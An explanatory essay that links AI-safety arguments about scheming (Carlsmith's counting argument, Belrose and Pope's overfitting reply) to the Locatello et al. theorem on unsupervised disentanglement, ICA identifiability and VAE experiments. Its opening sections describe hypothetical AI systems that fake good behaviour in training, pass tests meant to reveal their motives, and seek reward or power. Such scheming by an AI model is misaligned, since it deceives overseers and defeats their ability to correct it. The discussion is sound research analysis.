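# The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement and whether a learner can separate goals from capabilities

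## The question: could training fix what an agent can do and leave open what it wants?

In AI safety research, *scheming* means performing well in training as a way of gaining power later. An AI system that schemes understands that it is in training, works out what its developers reward and supplies it. Carlsmith (2023) used this definition in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether ordinary training methods would produce such systems, and put the chance at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The estimates differ partly because Carlsmith assumes from the outset that the model has goals, while Belrose and Pope consider future AI systems generally. But they also disagree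 about a piece of reasoning that Carlsmith calls the counting argument.

Their disagreement reflects a more general question about learning. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes them in small steps, each chosen to improve the network's score on some training examples. That score depends only on behaviour. An agent's behaviour depends on both its abilities and its aims, and different combinations can produce the same behaviour. For example, a chess player who wants to win and one who wants to impress a spectator may make identical moves. So training might settle an agent's abilities but not its aim, in which case good behaviour in training would be poor evidence about the aim.

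### The counting argument

Carlsmith's running example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. A model could score highly because it values gold coins, because it values something that almost always coincides with them, such as gold round objects in a world where the only gold round objects are coins, or because it values the reward itself. These models all need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since collecting coins now would help it get through training with a chance to pursue any of those goals later. This assumes that scheming is a good strategy for such goals, which Carlsmith treats as an open question. If it is, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal,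 we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet factories build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training doesn't select goals at random either. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps cancel that imbalance, and a large training run may well have more than a million steps.

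Deciding what to count is also difficult. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows which cuisine Bob likes, it is unclear how much the number of restaurants should affect a guess about where he ate. Carlsmith therefore relies most on a looser version, the hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled but still finds it persuasive.

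### The overfitting argument

Belrose and Pope answered with a parody of the argument. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. An overfit network can do almost anything on examples it has not seen, while one that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function. So "more" networks overfit than generalize, and by the same reasoning SGD should produce one that overfits, but it usually does not.

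Their worked case is an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of inputs, and 19,999 possible sums. Think of a function as a complete table with an answer for every pair. The number of possible tables is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

About $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ tables give the right answers to all 992 training problems, and exactly one of them is addition. Many others come close to addition, but they are a tiny share of the total. A table filled in at random gets one answer in 19,999 right on average, so it would typically be correct on some 5,000 of the unseen pairs, while a 50 per cent score needs about 50 million. When Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of tables that beat 50 per cent, their software rounded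 it to zero. (If the test covers every unseen pair, the binomial formula gives roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$.) A learner that drew at random from the tables that fit the training set would therefore fail on new sums practically every time, whereas the real networks learned to add.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad tables. Goldstein's group deliberately produced bad networks by rewarding them for poor results on held-out examples. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test. Many of them were close, in the space of parameter settings, to the good network that SGD found without that reward. In one run, SGD found a network with 98.5 per cent test accuracy, surrounded by networks below 53 per cent. The effect of network size is also evidence against the counting argument.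 Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, yet they usually generalize better than narrow ones.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A falling die can turn about three axes, and someone who gave every orientation equal probability would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. Belrose and Pope extend the criticism to the hazy version, since "lots of ways to overfit" once sounded just as worrying to machine learning researchers.

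Several readers commented under the essay that its authors should have counted parameter settings instead of tables. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, so addition no longer looks like an improbable result. Another reader asked what the counting was still useful for after that correction. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6 because the guesses are not equally probable.

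The parody defeats the strict argument, or at least any version that treats all solutions that fit the training data as equally likely. Inferring "probably a schemer" from "more schemers" requires some claim about which solutions the learner favours. The parody does less to weaken the underlying worry. Testing on unseen problems can distinguish a network that has learned to add from one that has memorised 992 answers, but not a schemer from a non-schemer, because a competent schemer also gets the unseen problems right. One of the replies pointed out that every goal is compatible with the problems solved in training, provided the agent that has it is willing and able to scheme.

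### The reply: a bias towards capability, and none among goals

This allows a reply that accepts all the evidence about generalization but applies it only to capabilities. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicted that AI capabilities would at some point generalize far beyond training, and that alignment, meaning the fit between a system's aims and its developers' intentions, would not generalize with them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, supplies a mechanism. General capabilities improve the score on almost any task, so almost any training will build them, even if it goes wrong. If engineers mean to have a model memorise weather data but accidentally feed it Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be worse at weather than they hoped but will still know more than it did before. But only training signals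 that somebody has deliberately designed around human values push a model towards those values, and a mistake in the design pushes it somewhere else.

In its simplest form, the reply is that a learner could have a strong bias towards general capability but no bias among the goals that fit its training. Networks would then generalize, as they do, and the counting argument would still apply to goals.

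The Goodfire post goes further than claiming that training is indifferent to goals, and argues that training could select against the intended one. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its effort wondering whether ten million calculus problems are a good use of its time, and would lose out to an AI with a stranger goal and fewer distractions. This argument doesn't depend on counting possible goals, but it needs evidence, and the post offers only imagined cases. The theorem described in the next section bears only on the claim of indifference.

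Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reach a similar point with a more explicit model. They consider a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. In their simplified causal model, three different kinds of motivation can do as well as possible in training: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming for some long-term end, and a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce the same behaviour. Since reward doesn't distinguish between these, which one emerges depends on other influences, such as habits left over from earlier training and a preference for simple or fast computations. Mallen and Shlegeris list the counting argument as one influence in favour of scheming, alongside others against it. The difference matters in practice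 because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) emphasises, motivations that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use.

Most of this reasoning is still not based on experiments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, says that qualitative arguments dominate the discussion of how traits spread in training, and offers a formal framework for measuring the pressures involved.

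### Inductive bias, factors of variation and identifiability

The dispute keeps coming back to what a learner does when its data do not decide. Machine learning has a vocabulary for this.

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and guesses 16 has assumed that each number is double the one before. The rule "add 2, then 4, then 6" fits just as well and gives 14, so the preference for doubling comes from the person guessing. Carlsmith notes that a bias can even outweigh the data, just as scientists sometimes keep a simple theory that fits slightly worse than a complicated one.

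A *factor of variation* is one of the separate quantities that we assume generated the data. In a set of photographs of a parked car, the factors might be the car's colour, the camera's position and the time of day. A photograph contains only a grid of pixels, and each factor affects many pixels at once.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available evidence determines it uniquely, up to harmless differences such as relabelling or rescaling. Suppose someone knows only that a rectangular room has a floor area of 12 square metres. The room could be 3 metres by 4 or 2 by 6, and measuring the area more precisely would not settle which, so its sides are not identifiable from its area. If they also know that the perimeter is 14 metres, the room must be 3 by 4. Which side to call the length is still open, but that is only a difference in labelling.

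Neural networks lack identifiability in this sense. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that many parameter settings can reach the same score on the training data, and that some of them may solve the problem in qualitatively different ways and so behave differently outside that data. Their general point does not establish the narrower claim that training can fix an agent's capabilities while leaving its goal open.

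### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether a learner can separate goals from capabilities may be a question about the data, the network or an observer. The example of a car that drives to the railway station every morning and always parks by the café next door illustrates how these three questions differ.

The data do not determine the split between goals and capabilities. The record of the car's journeys fits a car headed for the station and a car headed for the café equally well. It also fits a car that has no destination and only follows a fixed series of turns. Recording more mornings would not settle which description is correct.

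*Does the trained network separate goals from capabilities?* A car's satellite navigation system stores the destination in one part, and a driver can change it without altering the part that finds routes. A tram has no such part. Carlsmith calls the equivalent part of an AI a "goal slot", and doubts that real networks need to have such a cleanly separate part. Whether a particular network has one is a question of fact that its training data need not settle. Its inductive biases might have produced a clean split even though the data were also compatible with goals and capabilities being entangled.

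An observer may be unable to find the split between an agent's goals and its capabilities, even if it exists. Someone might open the car and read the navigation screen, or close the station and see where the car goes. If neither is possible, the destination may exist but remain unknown. Carlsmith's schemers make this problem acute because they behave well on tests meant to reveal their motives, and investigators may lack the tools to read a network's internal workings. An observer could also make the opposite mistake, inferring that a system contains a goal because it is useful to describe the system as seeking something, when no part of the system corresponds to that description. Mallen and Shlegeris say explicitly that they use "motivations" to predict what an AI will do, without making claims about the mechanisms inside it.

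Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Even if training data do not determine a goal, the trained agent may still have one, and an agent may have a definite goal that no record of its behaviour would reveal.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that a learner cannot in general recover the separate factors behind its data without inductive biases or some supervision. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even unlimited data would not change this. If goals and capabilities are factors behind an agent's behaviour in the way that colour and position are factors behind a picture, a similar limit might apply to them. None of the works named here draws this comparison, and the analogy could fail at several points. For example, a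 goal may not be a factor of this kind at all.

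## What the impossibility theorem proves, and what 12,000 trained models showed

The theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* is about unsupervised learning, in which a learner receives observations, such as pictures, without labels. Francesco Locatello and colleagues assume that each observation arises in two steps. First, a random process picks values for the factors of variation $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, which for a picture might be an object's position and brightness. Then a second process turns these values into an observation $\mathbf{x}$, for example by drawing the picture. The learner sees many values of $\mathbf{x}$ but never sees $\mathbf{z}$.

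The learner has to convert each observation into a *representation*, a fairly short list of numbers that keeps the useful information. In a *disentangled representation*, changing one factor of variation changes only one part of the list. If the object moves to the right and nothing else changes, only one number changes. In an entangled representation, several numbers change together. An entangled representation can still keep all the information. For example, you can work out two numbers from their sum and difference, but changing either number changes both the sum and the difference.

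### The theorem

Suppose there are at least two factors and they are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. In symbols, $d > 1$ and the joint probability density is a product of separate densities:

$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i).$$

Then there are infinitely many functions $f$ that turn the list of factors into a new list of the same length and have the following properties:

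- Each $f$ is a bijection from the set of possible factor values to itself, so the old list can always be worked out from the new one.
- Changing any one of the old factors changes every one of the new ones: $\partial f_i(\mathbf{u}) / \partial u_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, at almost every point $\mathbf{u}$. ("Almost every" allows for exceptions that have zero probability.)
- The new list has exactly the same joint distribution as the old one: for any region $R$ of possible values, $P(f(\mathbf{z}) \in R) = P(\mathbf{z} \in R)$.

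The last property is the surprising one, because mixing independent quantities usually makes them dependent. If someone rolls two dice and reports only the sum and the difference, a listener who hears that the sum is 12 knows that the difference is 0. That dependence would reveal the mixing. The theorem proves that there is always some way to mix continuous factors so that the new factors are also independent and have the same individual distributions as the old ones.

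Real factors are often dependent. In street photographs, for instance, headlights are more likely to be on when the sky is dark. Locatello and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem applies only to independent factors. They expect a similar result for dependent ones but do not prove it.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly. Two factors can be mixed by treating them as coordinates on a plane and rotating the plane, but this usually changes their distribution. For example, if both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The proof therefore first converts the factors to a distribution that rotation doesn't change.

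It begins by replacing each factor with its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1:

$$g_i(\mathbf{v}) = P(z_i \leq v_i).$$

A value that exceeds 90 per cent of the factor's values becomes 0.9, its percentile. The percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the factor's original distribution.

The next step maps each percentile to the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This step is $h_i(\mathbf{v}) = \psi^{-1}(v_i)$, where $\psi$ gives the percentile of a point on that curve. It maps 0.5 to 0 and 0.9 to about 1.28. Both steps so far treat each factor separately, so the factors haven't been mixed yet.

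The mixing happens when the proof multiplies the list by an orthogonal matrix $\mathbf{A}$, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances. The joint density of $d$ independent standard normal variables at a point $\mathbf{y}$ is

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{y}\|^2\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from $\mathbf{y}$ to the origin. A rotation keeps that distance the same, so the rotated variables are again independent and standard normal, although each is now a blend of all the old ones.

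Finally, the proof undoes the first two steps, which returns the variables to their original distributions. The whole function is

$$f(\mathbf{u}) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(\mathbf{A}\, h(g(\mathbf{u})))\big).$$

Since only $\mathbf{A}$ mixes the factors, old factor $j$ affects new factor $i$ exactly when the matrix entry $A_{ij}$ is not zero. The proof therefore needs orthogonal matrices with no zero entries, which it constructs using a standard method called a Householder transformation. If $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 0.5, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector whose first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other entries are all $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$, then $\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{I} - 2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^T$ is such a matrix. With three factors and $\alpha = 1/3$, for example, the matrix has $1/3$ along the diagonal and $-2/3$ everywhere else. Each choice of $\alpha$ gives a different matrix,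 so there are infinitely many functions $f$.

### An example with two factors

Imagine a program that draws a disc. It picks the disc's horizontal position and its brightness independently, each uniformly between 0 and 1. The factors are already uniform, so the percentile step does nothing. The other steps, with a rotation of 45 degrees, turn position $u_1$ and brightness $u_2$ into

$$w_1 = \psi\left(\frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad w_2 = \psi\left(\frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{where } a = \psi^{-1}(u_1),\; b = \psi^{-1}(u_2).$$

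A disc in the middle of the picture with medium brightness has the factors (0.5, 0.5). Both convert to 0 on the bell curve, and rotation leaves the origin where it is, so the new pair is also (0.5, 0.5). If the disc moves to 0.9 and its brightness stays the same, the normal values become 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to about (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the disc's position has changed both of the new numbers.

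| Position and brightness | Normal values | After rotation | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |

Over many pictures, the new pairs spread evenly over the unit square, just as the old pairs do. Someone given a long list of the new pairs without the pictures could not tell that they were not positions and brightnesses.

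A second program could generate the pictures by picking $w_1$ and $w_2$ uniformly, converting them back to a position and a brightness, and drawing the disc. In this program, raising $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.9 while keeping $w_2$ at 0.5 would move the disc right to 0.82 and darken it to 0.18. The two programs produce every picture with the same probability. A learner whose representation has one number for position and one for brightness is perfectly disentangled with respect to the first program and completely entangled with respect to the second. The reverse is true of a learner that represents $w_1$ and $w_2$.

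Most people would say that position and brightness are the real factors, and they may be right. They are drawing on knowledge that can't be learned from how often each picture appears, such as that objects often move without getting darker. This knowledge gives them an inductive bias that happens to suit this program.

### Why more data do not help

With more pictures, a learner can estimate more accurately how often each kind of picture occurs. In the limit it knows the distribution $P(\mathbf{x})$ exactly. If $\hat{\mathbf{z}} = f(\mathbf{z})$ is the entangled list, then

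$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \int p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z})\, p(\mathbf{z})\, d\mathbf{z} = \int p(\mathbf{x} \mid \hat{\mathbf{z}})\, p(\hat{\mathbf{z}})\, d\hat{\mathbf{z}},$$

so perfect knowledge of $P(\mathbf{x})$ favours neither account. It would not even help to tell the learner the exact distribution of the true factors, since the entangled ones have the same distribution.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* contrasts this with supervised learning. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by looking at the most similar labelled examples. It makes mistakes when it has few labelled examples, but its accuracy can approach the best possible as their number grows. The learner in the theorem lacks the right kind of data, so more of the same data would not help it.

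Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simpler case of the same problem. Someone who tosses a real coin often enough can learn its probability of landing heads. Suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. It is about 84 per cent when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, and the same when they are both 10. Even an endless record of tosses would reveal only the ratio, not the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

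### When mixtures can be separated

Statisticians had studied a version of this problem for decades before anyone trained a neural network to disentangle pictures. Two loudspeakers in a room play different pieces of music, and two microphones in different places each record a mixture of the two. The task is to recover the music from the recordings without knowing how the room mixed it. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, presents this "cocktail party problem" as the standard example of linear independent component analysis (ICA). The model is

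$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{Z} + \boldsymbol{\mu},$$

where $\mathbf{Z}$ contains the independent sources, $\mathbf{X}$ the recordings, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ a constant offset and $\mathbf{A}$ the unknown matrix that mixes the sources. (This $\mathbf{A}$ can be any invertible matrix, whereas the one in the proof had to be orthogonal.)

Here the sources are identifiable from the recordings, up to their order, scale and a constant shift, if there are as many recordings as sources, the matrix is invertible, there is no noise and at most one source is Gaussian (normally distributed). The remaining ambiguities are harmless. We can't tell from the recordings which piece of music should count as the first. We also can't tell how loud a piece was at the loudspeaker, because doubling a source and halving its share in the mixture gives the same recording.

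The condition about Gaussian sources exists for the same reason that the rotation in Locatello's proof works. Rotating two independent standard Gaussian sources produces two different signals that are also independent, standard and Gaussian, so no one can tell from the recordings which pair the loudspeakers played. Forré points out that this is a real limit, not a weakness of the proofs. A single Gaussian source doesn't cause this problem because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with.

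Covariances, which measure how strongly pairs of signals vary together, are not enough to determine the mixing matrix either. Two recordings give two variances and one covariance, but the matrix has four unknown entries. Ten recordings give 55 measurements for 100 unknowns. A Gaussian distribution contains no information beyond its means, variances and covariances, but other distributions do. For example, two independent uniform sources fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. The rotated signals are uncorrelated but not independent, because at the far right corner of the diamond the vertical coordinate has to be close to the middle.

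Hyvärinen and colleagues explain how a method can exploit this. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the quantities themselves. A mixture of two pieces of music is therefore usually more Gaussian than either piece, and an algorithm can recover the sources by searching for the combinations of recordings that look least Gaussian.

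They also give a short proof for sources with finite variance and smooth densities. After a standard rescaling, any rival set of signals must be related to the true sources by an orthogonal matrix $\mathbf{U}$. If the rival signals are also independent, their joint log-density is a sum of separate terms, one for each signal, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{U}^T$ must therefore be diagonal, where $\mathbf{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log-densities. For standard Gaussian sources, those second derivatives all equal the same constant, so every rotation satisfies the condition. For non-Gaussian sources, they vary from point to point, and one can pick a point where they all differ. At that point, the only matrices $\mathbf{U}$ that satisfy the condition are those that reorder the sources or flip their signs.

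### Why nonlinear mixtures are different

Pictures are not linear mixtures of their factors. Averaging a picture of a disc on the left with one of a disc on the right gives two faint discs, not one disc in the middle. To cover such cases, one has to replace the matrix with a general function, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{s})$, but the sources are then no longer identifiable. Here $\mathbf{s}$ stands for the sources, and $\mathbf{f}$ only has to be smooth and invertible.

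Georges Darmois had already found the reason by 1952. For any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, he defined a third as

$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

People's heights and weights are strongly related, but the same information can be expressed as two independent numbers. One is a person's height, and the other is the percentile of their weight among people of exactly the same height. This percentile is independent of height because half of all tall people are above the median weight for tall people, half of all short people are above the median for short people, and the same holds for every other percentile and height. We could also start with weight and compute the percentile of each person's height among people of that weight, or start with some mixture of the two. Every choice gives a pair of independent components, so we can't tell which pair is right from independence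 alone.

In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in a paper on the existence and uniqueness of solutions to nonlinear ICA. Data with any number of variables can always be split into independent components, and if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are infinitely many ways to do it. Hyvärinen writes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. The 1999 paper also gave an identifiable version, which requires a strong restriction on the mixing function.

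Non-Gaussian sources make the linear problem solvable, but they don't help with the nonlinear one. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, note that a simple transformation can give any continuous variable any distribution. Locatello's proof relies on the same fact. In linear ICA, only Gaussian sources can be rotated undetectably, but a nonlinear function can first make every source Gaussian, so the same problem arises for all of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) concludes that, for nonlinear mixtures, finding independent components is different from finding the original sources.

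The theorem was therefore less surprising to specialists than its reception in machine learning might suggest. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a slight variation on Darmois's construction, and Locatello and colleagues add "perhaps unsurprisingly" when they announce it. They say its main novelty is that it explicitly constructs two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. That construction connected the older results to the definition of disentanglement that researchers were using at the time, when many of them were trying to disentangle pictures by making the parts of a representation independent.

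### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers *arbitrary* generative models, so it makes no assumptions about how the factors produce the observations. Locatello and colleagues write that the theorem "does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice". The process that generates real pictures may have structure that a suitable learner can exploit.

They argue that the learner needs an inductive bias and that the data must be such that this bias favours the correct solutions. In the disc example, a learner might prefer the simpler drawing program. If simplicity means something like code length, this would favour the program that uses position and brightness directly, because the other needs an extra conversion before it can draw anything. This preference would give the right answer only if the world works like the first program, and the pictures would be the same if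 it worked like the second.

The theorem proves that infinitely many entangled solutions fit the data as well as the disentangled one, but it doesn't establish how likely a learner is to arrive at an entangled one. A large number of bad solutions doesn't necessarily make a bad outcome probable, as Belrose and Pope's addition example illustrated. Experiments are needed to find out whether the inductive biases of real learners lead them to disentangled representations.

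### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues ran such an experiment on the leading methods at the time. The results date from 2018 and come from relatively small networks trained on simple images, so they are evidence about that generation of methods.

All the methods were variants of the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. In a VAE, one neural network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a short code, and another, the decoder, tries to redraw the picture from that code. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises codes that stray from a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal one with independent parts. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that choosing a normal distribution brings back the classical problem of rotation, even without any nonlinear mixing.

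One variant, the β-VAE, increases the penalty by a factor $\beta$ greater than 1. Its training objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{z})\big),$$

averaged over the training pictures. The first term measures how well the decoder redraws the picture, and the second measures how far the code's distribution $q$ departs from the fixed distribution $p$. AnnealedVAE starts with a very tight limit on the information in the code and gradually relaxes it, in the hope that the encoder will learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE directly penalise statistical dependence between the parts of the code, while DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between them.

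These methods all push the parts of the code towards independence. The theorem implies that this cannot be enough, since the parts of an entangled code can be just as independent as those of a disentangled one. If the methods worked, it had to be because of something else, such as the limit on information, the design of the networks or the nature of the pictures.

The team trained each of the six methods at six strengths of its penalty, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting parameters. That makes $6 \times 6 \times 50 \times 7 = 12{,}600$ models, which would take about two and a half years to train on a single graphics processor of the time. The team gave every method the same network design, training settings and code length of ten numbers to isolate the effect of the methods.

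Four of the data sets already existed: dSprites (flat white shapes), Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. The team made the other three from dSprites by giving the shapes random colours, or by placing them on a noisy background or on patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The team knew the true factors of every picture but did not give them to the methods, and used them afterwards to score the results.

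Because researchers had not agreed on one definition of disentanglement, the team computed six scores. The FactorVAE score takes a batch of pictures that share the value of one factor, finds the part of the code that varies least across the batch, and tests whether this reveals which factor was held constant. The Mutual Information Gap measures how much more information the most informative part of the code carries about a factor than the second most informative part does. All the scores except one called Modularity tended to agree with each other, though how closely depended on the data set.

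### What the models showed

The methods largely succeeded in making their sampled codes uncorrelated. A VAE's encoder gives an average and a spread for each part of the code, then draws a random sample from that range. But researchers normally use the averages as the representation, and for most methods a stronger penalty made the averages more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the averages directly.

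The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average across the data sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed explained the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. The percentages depend on the settings tested. Locatello and colleagues fixed six penalty strengths for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

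The effect of the random seed is the result most relevant to the theorem. Two runs with the same data, method, penalty and network design could still differ considerably in how well they separated the factors. This shows that the inductive biases of these methods were too weak to produce a disentangled representation reliably. It doesn't prove that the low-scoring runs had found one of the functions in the theorem, because a low score can have other causes, such as a code that leaves out a factor.

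Some runs did score well, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether these could be identified without knowing the true factors. They checked whether disentanglement was associated with quantities that can be measured without labels, such as how accurately the decoder reconstructed the pictures or how correlated the parts of the code were. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern. They also looked for a rule of thumb for setting the penalty strength, and found none that worked across methods and data sets.

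Another approach was to choose the settings on a data set with labels and then use them elsewhere. To test this, the team repeatedly picked a seed, a score and a data set at random, found the method and penalty strength that scored highest there, and compared a model with those settings to a randomly chosen model. When only the seed changed for the comparison, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice in 80.7 per cent of 10,000 trials. The figure was 62.6 per cent with a different score on the same data set, and 59.3 per cent with the same score on a different data set. When both changed, it fell to 54.9 per cent, which is hardly better than chance, since ties counted as successes.

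The labels therefore helped mainly on the data set they came from, where unsupervised learning was supposed to work without them. Even good settings did not help anyone tell a good random seed from a bad one.

Researchers had also hoped that disentangled representations would make later learning more efficient. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and comparing accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably need fewer examples. They advise caution about this result because few of their models were reliably disentangled. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) cites newer studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness and for abstract visual reasoning.

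Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions. They also found that the scores differed systematically, partly because they defined disentanglement differently and partly because they estimated the relation between factors and code differently. They recommended that researchers state which inductive biases and forms of supervision their methods rely on. The original paper had already suggested looking beyond purely unsupervised learning, to data with some weak supervision or data that change over time.

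## What must be assumed before factors can be recovered

The impossibility theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about how the factors produce the data. Researchers have since found several assumptions that make the factors identifiable. They have also explained why variational autoencoders (VAEs) often separated factors even without a guarantee of identifiability.

### The accidental bias of variational autoencoders

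VAEs push their codes towards a standard normal distribution, which rotation does not change. Rotating the code and adjusting the decoder to undo the rotation therefore leaves both the network's images and the value of its ideal training objective the same. That objective does not favour storing one factor in each part of the code, yet β-VAEs often do so. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification people make when building VAEs.

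The encoder adds random noise to each part of the code. In standard VAEs the noise in one part is independent of the noise in the others, a choice that Rolínek and colleagues think people made for convenience. Less noise makes the redrawn picture more accurate but increases the penalty in the objective. The best compromise is to have less noise in the parts that affect the picture most than in the rest. Some rotations of the code allow a better compromise than others.

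Their example is a decoder that turns two numbers, $x$ and $y$, into three outputs: $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. If the noise in $x$ and $y$ has variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the average squared error it causes is

$$50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2,$$

since $4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2 = 50$ and $1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 3$. A given penalty fixes the product of the two variances. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{150}$, or about 24.5, with much less noise in $x$ than in $y$. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to about 52.4. The two numbers now matter almost equally, so there is little to gain from treating them differently. The best rotation of all is about 5 degrees from the original code and gives an error of 23.2. At that angle, the two numbers change the output in perpendicular directions.

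Rolínek and colleagues proved that this holds generally for the part of the error that comes from noise. That part of the error is smallest when the decoder is locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes to different parts of the code change the picture in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most, but a VAE can use different directions for different pictures. The proof approximates both the decoder and the penalty. In all their tests, the approximation to the penalty was accurate to within 3 per cent for over 90 per cent of training.

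Letting the noise in different parts of the code be correlated lowered the disentanglement score on the dSprites pictures from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor penalty, scored 0.09.

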